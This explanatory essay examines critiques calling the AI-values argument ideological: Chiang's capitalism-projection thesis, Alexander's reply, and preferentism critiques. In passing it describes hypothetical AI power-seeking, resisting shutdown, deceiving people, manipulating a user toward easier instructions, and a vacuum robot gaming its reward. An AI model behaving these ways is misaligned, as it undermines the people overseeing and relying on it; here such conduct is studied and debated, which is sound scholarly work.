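# Ideological readings of the argument that a powerful AI's values matter

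## The argument about AI power and values, and what an ideological reading claims

Proponents of the value argument hold that because advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will be powerful, its values will largely decide what happens to people. By advanced AI they mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ, or superintelligence, which far exceeds humans at nearly all such tasks. The argument leads them to a research programme called alignment, which aims to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what some person or group intends or values. "Values" is used loosely here for whatever objectives steer a system's behaviour, and does not imply that the machine has a conscience.

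Critics answer that the argument expresses the politics of the people who make it. Some see capitalism in it, others libertarianism, technocracy or a utopian creed, and some add that who owns AI matters more than anything inside it. The objection is odd because a critic can make it without saying which premise is false. Judging it requires stating clearly both the argument and what critics mean by calling it "ideological."

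### The premises

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Advanced AI systems will have great influence over what happens in the world.
2. They will act on goals.
3. Those goals will not be good for people by default.
4. So it matters a great deal what advanced AI systems value.

The case for AI's influence usually starts from the influence of humans. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out that only a species able to plan, communicate and cooperate could build Tokyo or the Large Hadron Collider. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, must fit inside a skull, and has neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second. Computers have none of these limits, so Carlsmith thinks it very likely that artificial systems could reason much better than people. A popular, shorter argument for AI's influence is that humans control the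 fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control much of how they build AI.

In the argument, AI differs from other dangerous technology because it will act on goals. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but, as Carlsmith puts it, it isn't trying to spread. An agent that plans in pursuit of an objective would work against the people who tried to stop it. If a powerful AI did not act on goals, it would be a hazard like a reactor, and there would be little point in asking what it values.

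Two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), support the claim that good goals won't come by default. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so making a system smarter won't necessarily make it kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. In Bostrom's well-known illustration, a superintelligence with the goal of making paper clips gathers all the world's resources to make more of them, and humanity dies out along the way.

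*What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a Quanta Magazine column by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, gives a more everyday example. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised front-bumper collisions, and the robot started driving backwards.

Mitchell doubts the orthogonality thesis. In humans, she argues, intelligence is deeply interconnected with goals, a sense of self and a particular culture, and nothing in current psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence into which someone could insert a goal. She thinks a generally intelligent system would have to develop its goals through its own social and cultural upbringing. This is an objection to a premise, and its force doesn't depend on who makes it. It counts against the paper-clip picture, but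 less against the default premise, since a system that acquires its goals through an upbringing could still acquire bad ones.

Carlsmith's own version is longer and more demanding. He argues for six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and execute plans, and that understand what they would gain by having power over people.
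2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so and still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way, with damage above a trillion dollars.
5. The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
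6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the overall probability is the product of the six. If every step were given 60 per cent, the overall probability would be below 5 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

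The four-line value argument is much weaker than this, since a person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can still accept that the goals of a powerful system matter. The short version also leaves out the role of firms and governments, which Carlsmith's list includes in the premise about incentives and the part about what looks attractive to deploy, so that even the standard case for worrying about machine goals involves people with interests.

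### The conditional claim and the priority claim

Two claims of very different strength travel under the value argument's name.

The conditional claim is that if a system has great power and acts on goals, its goals shape outcomes. This is close to a truism, and few people would dispute it about a king or a central bank. Accepting it does not commit someone to a view on when such a system will arrive, how likely it is, or how hard alignment will be.

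The priority claim is that the machine's values matter more than who owns it or which institutions surround it. This comparison needs much more support than the conditional claim. Someone could fully accept the conditional claim and still think that owners will choose every AI's goals, which would make the question of what the machine values mostly a question about its owners.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, for example, accepts the weaker claim without the stronger. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he distinguishes "Orthodox" worriers, who think almost entirely about a misaligned AI that deceives people while working to destroy them, from "Reform" worriers like himself. Reform worriers entertain that possibility, but they worry at least as much about bad humans using powerful AI as a weapon, and they expect that danger much earlier.

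The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar combination by a more theoretical route in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. LaCroix borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent), who may not act in the principal's interest. Misalignment can then arise in the objectives designers give the system, in what people can observe about its workings, or in the choice of whose interests count. Fixing one of these does not fix the others, so a transparent system with a perfectly specified objective would still be misaligned if it served one group at the expense of another.

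In LaCroix's example, developers train a predictive policing system on biased arrest records, and the communities it affects most are the least able to correct it. LaCroix therefore accepts the conditional claim for present-day systems, that a badly specified objective does damage. But LaCroix also concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance, and accepting that conclusion means giving up the priority claim.

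People can easily talk past each other because the two claims differ. If a critic attacks the priority claim and a defender replies with the conditional claim, they can argue for a long time without actually disagreeing.

### Where the argument came from

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, presented the core of the argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. The published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), rejects the belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. Wiener cited a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of working and training. He also worried that a machine might act so fast that its operators would understand what went wrong only when it was too late to stop it.

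Wiener's version of this argument, made more than sixty years ago, raised questions about ownership as well as machine purposes, which is relevant to what later critics have said. Two of his three examples involve an owner. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, though complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. In the third example, a learning machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

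The British mathematician I. J. Good made a similar argument about machines' values in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He imagined a machine that could design a better machine, followed by an "explosion" in which people would hand over every problem of science and technology. The result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

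Good (1966, usually cited as 1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". An article on Gizmodo points out that later writers often drop this proviso. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good held that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

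Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, turned Good's speculation into a cause. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's intelligence explosion and write that the institute aims to reduce the risk of a resulting catastrophe. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) bluntly stated the default premise that an AI able to rearrange matter on a large scale would be fatal to people unless its goals specifically took account of them, even if it hated no one.

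Bostrom's two theses followed in 2012, and his bestseller *Superintelligence* introduced them to general readers in 2014. The computer scientist Stuart Russell then argued that combining a highly competent machine with humans who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly is enough to cause catastrophe. In *Human Compatible*, he argued that the right time to start worrying depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long a solution will take to prepare. By the time Mitchell wrote her column, dozens of institutes had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on alignment.

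The argument is older than the money and institutions now behind it. Wiener and Good were using it around 1960, so a critic who traces it to today's technology companies has to explain that earlier use. This history is less of a problem for a critic who targets the argument's current popularity.

### What it means to call a belief ideological

The French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined the word "ideology" in a prison cell during the Reign of Terror to name a science of ideas. Napoleon, who thought Tracy's circle were dreamers and windbags, helped turn it into an insult. The literary critic Terry Eagleton (1994) tells this story in his introduction to the anthology *Ideology*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberals have used the word to criticise unacknowledged partisanship, and conservatives have used it to criticise deliberate schemes to reform tradition. *Theories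 of Ideology* (Buchanan and Levinson, 2025) summarises a Marxist account in which capitalist ideology makes class divisions look natural, so that workers never consider changing them.

Eagleton's anthology includes a chapter from *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), in which the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished these uses of "ideology". In a purely descriptive sense, Geuss observed, every human group has an ideology, because its members have beliefs, attitudes and habits. Saying that alignment researchers or their critics have an ideology in this sense neither praises nor blames them.

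Critics who call the value argument ideological use the word in its pejorative sense, in which an ideology is a kind of delusion. They mean something like a set of beliefs that people hold because of their social position or interest, and that may hide or serve that interest. Geuss distinguished three dimensions of criticism that could make such an accusation correct. The fault may lie in how people came to hold the belief (genetic), in what the belief does in society (functional), or in the belief itself (epistemic).

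Critics who read the value argument as ideological make three kinds of charge. In a claim of origin, the critic explains where the belief came from. In a claim of function, the critic identifies whom the belief serves. In a claim of content, the critic finds political assumptions in the belief's premises. Geuss thought that interesting theories of ideology connect two or more of these, and critics of the value argument usually make several at once. The charges should still be assessed separately, because they need different evidence and would weaken the argument in different ways.

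All three claims also apply to the people who make them. Buchanan and Levinson ask how critics who live inside a society can be sure that its ideology has not distorted their critique as well. In the AI debate, both sides already make the accusation. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) list the complaints that the "Ethics" camp, which concentrates on harms AI already causes, and the "Alignment" camp make about each other, though they insist that both camps are stereotypes. One complaint is that the Ethics side's concerns are merely arguments about status, which is a claim of origin aimed at the critics.

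### What each charge would have to show

Critics who make a claim of origin point out that alignment researchers are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds. Bristow and colleagues report that some critics also say such people dwell on extinction because AI is unlikely to hurt them unless it hurts everyone else first. Even if all of this is correct, inferring directly from it that the argument is false would be the genetic fallacy. Geuss holds that an unsavoury history is a reason to examine a belief with more than the usual care, but is not by itself a good reason to reject it.

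He allowed one exception, for beliefs that people hold only from motives they could not acknowledge without seeing that they had no reason to hold them. Biography alone can show that social position produced a belief, but to damage the value argument this way, a critic also has to show that people did not hold the belief for the reasons they stated.

Critics who make a claim about function charge that talk of extinction diverts money and regulators' attention from present harms, and helps companies that cause those harms to recruit. Geuss distinguished beliefs that justify a group's power from beliefs that merely help to keep it in place. If people believe that a ruling class is strong and ruthless and that resistance is futile, their belief helps keep the rulers in power without justifying their rule. The belief may also be true. Similarly, the belief that AI will be enormously powerful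 could raise the standing of the companies that build it and still be correct.

Geuss allowed that a belief with bad effects is a delusion in one sense, if its holders keep it only because they do not know its effects. This suggests asking whether they would give up the belief once they learned them. An alignment researcher who learned that the value argument enriches AI companies might well stop repeating it to legislators, but would have no obvious reason to stop believing that a powerful system's goals shape outcomes. A claim about the argument's function, if the evidence supports it, therefore gives people reasons against acting on the priority claim when they decide what to fund, regulate and publicise, but it does not affect the conditional claim.

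A claim of content challenges the argument's premises directly, and of the three claims it does the most damage if a critic can establish it. Geuss's list of epistemic faults shows the forms it can take. One fault is presenting a value judgement as a statement of fact. Another is mistaking something people do for a natural process outside their control, and a critic might find this fault in anyone who treats the arrival of superintelligence as such a process. A third is mistaking the interest of one group for the interest of everyone. Bristow and colleagues report this complaint against Alignment, whose members present their priorities as impartial and in the general interest of humanity. The last fault on the list is failing to notice that a belief is self-fulfilling. The belief that someone will inevitably build AGI might be an example, if it moves people to build it.

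A critic who finds one of these faults in the alignment literature still has to name the premise that contains the assumption and show that the premise fails, or loses its support, once the assumption is removed. If a defender can restate the premise without the assumption, the critic has learned only about the defender's politics, not about the argument. A claim of content can also succeed in part. The conditional claim rests on so few assumptions that a critic has little to find, but the priority claim compares machines with human institutions, so it already contains a view about how far those institutions can be relied on to control what they build.

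## The claim that fear of AI is fear of capitalism in disguise

One much-quoted explanation of the fear of AI comes from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. In the summer of 2017, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told the National Governors Association that AI was a risk to the existence of civilisation. That December, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) asked why so many technologists believed this. He answered with the projection critique, that technologists imagine AI behaving like the companies they know.

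### The strawberry-picking AI

Chiang starts from an example that Musk gave to Vanity Fair, a version of Bostrom's paper-clip story. An AI told to pick strawberries keeps redesigning itself to pick more of them, and eventually works out that it would pick the most by destroying civilisation and covering the Earth in strawberry fields.

Chiang writes that most people find the strawberry-picker scenario absurd but technologists don't, perhaps because they are used to working with companies that behave this way. A start-up would love to grow exponentially, destroy its competitors and gain a monopoly, as the strawberry picker does. Chiang adds that the idea of superintelligence is vague enough to fit a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems no human can understand. He thinks Silicon Valley's choice to picture a ruthless monopolist instead reflects its own way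 of doing business.

Chiang then introduces "insight", the psychologists' word for a patient's awareness of their own illness. He uses it more broadly, for the ability to notice patterns in one's own behaviour. The strawberry picker can solve problems no human could, yet it never asks whether its plan is a good idea, something nearly every adult has done at some point. Chiang found this odd until it occurred to him that corporations lack insight too. The people who run them presumably have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and pushes them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides.

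Companies and imagined AIs also both lack outside control. Governments are supposed to restrain firms that can't restrain themselves, but in 2017 they had left the internet almost entirely unregulated. Chiang's example of what unrestrained firms do is Uber, which persuaded drivers with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. People who forecast superintelligence insist that nobody could switch it off.

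Chiang accepts that the people who worry about AI are probably sincere. He rejects the cruder explanation that technology companies spread the fear to distract people from the sale of their data, because Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, would then have been issuing the loudest warnings, and he was rather complacent about AI. But Chiang denies that the worriers' sincerity shows a real threat. He argues that billionaires like Musk and Bill Gates expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because that was their own attitude, and that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He asks companies only to recognise the consequences of what they do, not to abandon capitalism.

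Zuckerberg doesn't fit this explanation well, though. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things", and Chiang says that this ethos could serve as a blueprint for a civilisation-destroying AI. If running such a company makes people fear AI, Zuckerberg should have been afraid of it. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* also expects intelligent machines to play by the rules of capitalist society, and it looks forward to the better goods and services. Imagining AI as a capitalist evidently isn't enough to make someone afraid of it. Chiang could answer that projection explains what the fear looks like in people who have it, not who gets it, but that more modest claim is much harder to test.

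### Would anyone fear AI in Denmark?

Chiang put the idea more broadly in a 2021 New York Times podcast interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. Klein said that many technologists and moral philosophers worry that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and asked what that worry reflects. In *Ted Chiang* (Klein, 2022), an abridged repost of the transcript, Chiang answers that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same is true of most fears of technology.

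To show this, he imagines a world run on roughly Danish principles, with universal health care, child care for everyone, and perhaps free college and some kind of basic income. He thinks people there would worry much less about a new technology. In his view, companies lay people off to cut costs, not because technology is fundamentally about putting people out of work. With a strong safety net, people could judge a technology on its own merits, though he doesn't claim that all technology would become benign.

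The claim explains the fear of unemployment well. Losing a job to a machine is frightening mainly because of what happens to people without jobs, and Denmark has changed that. But the claim doesn't explain the fear Klein had asked about. A strawberry-picking AI with the goal of taking over the whole surface of the Earth would take over Denmark too, and social policies such as free child care would not slow it down. Denmark's approach might help earlier, when firms are deciding how to deploy such systems. Carlsmith's argument has a premise about incentives to build and deploy dangerous systems, and firms under less competitive pressure might deploy them more carefully. So capitalism could make the disaster more likely without being what people are really afraid of.

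A few minutes earlier, Chiang had given a reason for setting the extinction scenario aside. He expects software to advance slowly from something simpler than an amoeba to the level of an ant, then a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee, with no sudden leap past humans. He thinks people will make the machines suffer along the way, as they do animals. This forecast is about how software develops and has nothing to do with who profits from it.

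### Slow AIs and alpha males

The British novelist Charles Stross made the same comparison in the same month as Chiang's essay, in *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2017), a keynote to a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. They replace their staff much as a body replaces its cells, and can remove even a chief executive who damages the firm.

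Stross takes the comparison further than Chiang by applying instrumental convergence to companies. A firm may exist to brew beer or sell life insurance, but it needs revenue whatever its purpose, as a mammal needs to breathe. It usually gets the money by selling its product, but sometimes it tries to change the rules so that the money arrives regardless. His main example is the car, which needs fuel, roads and planning laws that favour drivers. He says car makers form a system with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, and that about one and a quarter million people die on its roads each year as a side effect of selling cars.

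He grants that regulation has tamed the car to some extent, since cars in the 1950s came without seat belts as standard. But regulation can fail if regulators come from the industry they regulate, or if the law arrives too late. The European Union's rule about cookie notices dates from 2011, when websites already had plenty of other ways to track people.

Stross predicts from this history that the law, which already struggles with slow AIs, will do worse with software that changes faster than courts can act. He names four dangers: propaganda aimed at individual voters, faked video, apps that use machine learning to make themselves addictive, and phone games that reward players for mob violence. In each case a company, a government or a fanatic uses the software against people. Stross saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming soon. His comparison therefore helps mostly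 in predicting what organisations will do with AI, and much less in predicting what an AI would do with goals of its own, though his point about speed applies to both.

Accounts also differ on who is projecting what. Cory Doctorow, reporting the talk on Boing Boing (2017), writes that captains of industry are projecting their fears of the businesses they "nominally command" onto computers. In Chiang's account, billionaires see their own ruthlessness in the machine, whereas in Doctorow's they fear companies they can't fully steer. Stross makes the charge only in passing, when he calls Musk's alarm "curiously mirror-blind", and his predictions don't depend on it.

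The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had offered a version without any economics almost three years earlier. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, complains that stories of robots deposing their masters "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that it doesn't supply the goal. Despots want to dominate because natural selection shaped certain circuits in one species of primate, and engineers don't need to copy them. He finds it telling that people who predict doom rarely imagine an AI that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to annihilate anyone. He also expected slow progress to leave plenty of time for safeguards, but that forecast has held up less well than his psychological argument.

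Pinker's separation of intelligence from goals is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to reach the opposite conclusion. Pinker infers that a machine won't seek power unless someone gives it a lust for power. Bostrom's argument doesn't require that lust, since a strawberry-picking machine has a use for land because strawberries grow on it. Whether this reasoning assumes a market economy is a separate dispute. In another reply, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker says that a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent and empower such a thing.

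Pinker's argument is similar to Chiang's point about insight, but it leaves out corporations, and that omission matters. If Chiang is right about corporations, sophisticated societies have already invented and empowered things that pursue one goal and ignore the rest. Both critiques treat fear of AI as projection, but Chiang's main evidence is a counterexample to Pinker's reassurance.

### Alexander's reply

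The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered Chiang in a 2018 Slate Star Codex post, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He agrees that corporations resemble superintelligent AI, and explains that both would be non-human optimizers, processes that relentlessly push towards one result. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. He expects such optimizers to have things in common, but warns against taking the comparison too far.

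Like a corporation, a superintelligence could understand what humans value and not care. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, Alexander writes, because it consists of people who know it, but nothing rewards the company for acting on that knowledge. Chiang found it strange that a machine could be brilliant and never question its plan. His own example answers the puzzle, since by his account corporations are full of people capable of questioning the plan, and they carry on. A strawberry-picking AI might even question whether covering the Earth in strawberries was a good idea and conclude that it was, because it would judge by the number of strawberries.

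Alexander's main objection is to using the likeness between companies and superintelligent AI as evidence that AI fears are absurd. People call the Pentagon budget a black hole, but during the long period when astronomers were unsure whether black holes existed, nobody tried to settle the matter by announcing that the real black hole was the Pentagon budget. He argues that the mistake is worse with AI because companies and AI resemble each other in how they work. Fusion power plants would work like stars, but it would be bizarre to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and that nobody will ever build one. By the same reasoning, the likeness doesn't support AI fears either, because the existence of companies doesn't show that superintelligence is coming.

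Alexander also objects to the diagnosis of projection. As a psychiatrist, he hesitates to make it about a patient he doesn't know very well, whereas Chiang made it about all of Silicon Valley. Alexander describes amateurs who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. He then parodies the diagnosis to show how easy it is to make. In one parody, Einstein was a superstar whose fame helped science departments suck up resources that should have gone to the humanities, so physicists like him imagined giant stars sucking in everything around them. In another, Watson and Crick worked closely together, so they imagined two intertwined molecules.

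Critics have traced the fear of AI to different sources. Chiang attributes it to start-up culture, and Pinker to male primate psychology. Stross, in the same talk that presents corporations as slow AIs, calls the belief in a coming technological singularity a reinvention of Christianity. Each reading fits tolerably well, and all might be partly true, but a good fit doesn't show that any of them is true. Choosing between them would require testing, for example, whether worry about AI is greater among people who have spent more years running start-ups, have more testosterone, or had a Christian upbringing. None of the three writers offers evidence of that kind.

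Alexander's last objection is that the worry didn't start in Silicon Valley. He says it came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. Alexander could have gone back much further, to Wiener and Good around 1960. He compares Chiang's essay to an imaginary one that dismisses global warming because Hollywood celebrities campaign about it and Hollywood has a problem with sexual harassment.

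Chiang can partly answer this objection, because he asked why technologists believe the story, and they could believe it for bad reasons without having invented it. But his explanation then leaves out believers who weren't technologists, such as Hawking. They might have had a good reason to believe it, and that reason might have persuaded some of the technologists as well.

Alexander's parodies are funny partly because black holes, DNA and global warming are real, but they don't show that AI risk is real too, which is the question at issue. One reader complained in the comments that the post gave him no more reason for belief than a bare assurance would have. Alexander told another commenter that he would respond to an argument about AI itself when Chiang made one.

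That commenter, who writes as Sniffnoy, pointed out that Chiang had made such an argument when he remarked that superintelligence could take almost any form with equal justification. The remark does bear on the premise that a superintelligence would have bad goals by default. Other commenters thought it was self-defeating. One wrote that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only someone lacking imagination would suppose that most of them are safe to live with. Another argued that Chiang's harmless mathematician, if he cared only about proving theorems and had the power, would turn the atoms of other people's bodies into more brain to prove them with.

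### Was Chiang denying AI risk?

Several of Alexander's readers thought he had attacked an argument that Chiang never made. One, komponisto, summarised Chiang's essay as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that tech billionaires think AI is dangerous. This could count against AI risk only if capitalism were harmless, which is the opposite of Chiang's view. Another reader, danielsodash, thought Chiang was using Musk's fears to examine capitalism, and suggested worrying about both AI and capitalism. A third, yodelyak, added that companies that put money first are the most likely to build a self-improving AI, so making capitalism less ruthless would make AI safer.

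They are right about the logic, but they read the text too generously. Chiang wrote that sincere fears of superintelligence need not reflect a real threat, and immediately said what they reflect instead. He wrote that AlphaGo Zero, which had recently triumphed at the board game Go, didn't make him worry about a superintelligence waking up, and that people had no need to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division. He has kept to this view. University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* says he argues in a New Yorker essay from the time of the Klein interview that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. In his later essay on AI and labour, as NAB Amplify summarises it, he is unconvinced that an AI would develop its own goals and stop people from turning it off.

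Chiang doubts that superintelligence is a danger, and his arguments concern how software improves. A convinced capitalist could accept all of them. His comparison with corporations serves a different purpose in the essay, and readers who confuse it with these arguments will think his case against AI risk is stronger than it is.

### What the likeness supports

People have concluded from the comparison that AI risk is unreal, that it is real but secondary, or that capitalism is dangerous for similar reasons.

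Explaining the fear of AI as a projection, on the grounds that the feared AI resembles a corporation, doesn't support the conclusion that AI risk is unreal. If anything, the resemblance slightly supports the opposite conclusion. Chiang describes a corporation as an artificial thing that pursues a narrow goal, harms people in the process, and isn't stopped by the intelligence of its parts. Anyone who doubted that such a thing was possible would also have to doubt his account of Facebook.

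A better way to reach the same conclusion is to use the likeness between AI and corporations against the argument's premises. AI Impacts notes that one argument for AI risk also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations. Companies have existed for centuries and humanity is still here, so a sceptic could say the argument proves too much.

The strength of this argument depends on how closely companies resemble a superintelligence, and their abilities are only loosely similar. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* puts corporations between below human level and high human level on most tasks, and above any individual only on work that many people can do in parallel. AISafety.info explains that, among Bostrom's kinds of superintelligence, companies come closest to the collective kind, but he reserves even that term for systems much more powerful than current human groups.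 Companies also depend on employees, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. People's survival of Standard Oil is therefore only weak evidence that they would survive a far more capable system that doesn't need employees.

To show that AI risk is secondary to the danger from capitalism, a critic has to compare the size and timing of the two. Chiang describes the danger from capitalism well, and it was already visible in 2017, when it was almost impossible to run a business online without Google. But a resemblance between capitalism and AI can't show which danger is bigger, and Stross's version of the analogy suggests that faster optimizers will be harder to control than slow ones.

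Chiang calls it ironic that people want to align superintelligent machines with human goals when they have done nothing to align Facebook and Amazon with the public good. This comes close to a more practical case for dealing with companies first, since one could reasonably infer that society should practise on them before it tries to align AI. But the failure to align these companies is also evidence that powerful optimizers don't acquire good goals by default, which is a premise of the value argument. Anyone persuaded by Chiang's point therefore has a reason to worry more about AI as well as about Amazon.

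The likeness does support the conclusion that capitalism is dangerous for similar reasons, and it is fair to ask Musk to be consistent about this. Anyone who fears the strawberry picker because powerful things that pursue a single measure sacrifice everything else to it has the same reason to fear a powerful company, to the extent that the company behaves that way, which varies. Stross concedes that real corporations, unlike paper-clip maximizers, have several goals at once, including their stated purpose, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge.

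The likeness is less clearly specific to capitalism. In *An Existing Ecologically Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers treats for-profit firms as one species in a genus that also includes charities, unions, churches and governments, each with its own goals. Firms stand out because their goal, shareholder value, is so explicit. A state ministry pursuing a production quota would also be an optimizer, and one of Alexander's readers thought singling out corporations took a lot of motivated reasoning. Chiang would have to answer with his claim that markets erode the judgement of the people who work in them. That may well be true, but he asserts it without comparing markets with anything else.

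The comparison also commits Chiang to more of the value argument than he seems to notice. He complains that Facebook became very powerful while pursuing goals that nobody had aligned with the public good, which is the conditional claim applied to a company instead of a machine.

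## The claim that the argument carries libertarian and technocratic assumptions

Chiang's critique is mostly about where the fear of AI comes from. Other critics call the argument's premises libertarian or technocratic. Libertarians trust markets and distrust the state. Technocrats want experts to make decisions that would otherwise fall to voters. The labels are in tension because most libertarians strongly oppose government by experts, but an argument could contain some assumptions of each kind.

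These critics say that the imagined AI is the rational individual of market economics, that alignment researchers treat a political question as an engineering problem, and that people in the field assume that AGI is inevitable and that private companies are the only way to get it.

### The machine as an economic agent

Economists often model a person as someone who ranks all possible outcomes and picks the highest one available. If the ranking obeys certain rules, a utility function can represent it by giving every outcome a number. When outcomes are uncertain, the rational person takes each action, multiplies the number of each possible outcome by its probability, and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. This is called maximising expected utility. Musk's strawberry picker fits the same model, with a very strange ranking of outcomes.

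Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that alignment researchers have taken over this model with too little question. They call the result "preferentism" and divide it into four theses:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, so researchers should design and analyse AI by that standard.
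3. To align an AI with one person is to make it maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
4. To align an AI with many people is to make it maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences.

They object to the first thesis because a preference contains very little information. It shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. People work out their preferences from values such as honesty or health, and sometimes they can't trade one value against another. Someone might have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a rich country where she has no political freedom, and find that neither is better but they aren't equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it must give one country a higher number or give both the same number.

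The second thesis matters more to the value argument. Alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility, partly because a clever trader could exploit an agent that didn't. If the emigrant held a visa for the free country, for example, she wouldn't object to swapping it for a visa to the rich one. She also wouldn't object to paying the trader a hundred dollars to swap back, because a hundred dollars is too little to decide a choice this hard. She would then have her original visa and a hundred dollars less.

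Following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. She gave up the free country in the first swap, so she refuses to take it back on worse terms. An agent that follows this rule can leave some options unranked without being exploited, so a rational agent doesn't have to be a utility maximiser.

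This weakens one argument for the premise that powerful AI will have bad goals by default. Researchers have shown that, for a wide range of utility functions with no time limit, a maximiser seeks power over its environment and resists shutdown if it knows about the off switch. Those results needn't apply to an AI that isn't a maximiser. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer AI that works like a tool, pursuing a goal within one task and having no preference about which task comes next.

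But they don't claim to have removed every support. They accept that studying how engineers train a system can also suggest ways it could become deceptive or seek power. They also describe an assistant that is rewarded for following instructions and cares about its total reward across all its tasks, which gives it a reason to talk its user into giving it easier instructions. They propose a design that would avoid this, but add that nobody yet knows how to engineer it at scale.

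Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common preferentism is. They started with four highly cited papers, collected 576 later papers that cite them, and kept 94 that seriously discuss value alignment. Two of the reviewers read each one. They found that:

- 79 per cent of the papers never define or describe values;
- 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for values;
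- 87 per cent use utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly;
- 91 per cent don't refer to any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

In their review, Smart and colleagues also make the critique more political. Drawing on the anthropologist David Graeber, they argue that the economists' model describes people in market societies and presents their behaviour as human nature, though humans spent 99 per cent of their history without market economies. They also describe a trend they call "alignment without humans", in which some researchers find human raters slow, expensive or unreliable and replace them with language models. People then lose even the small say that a preference survey gave them.

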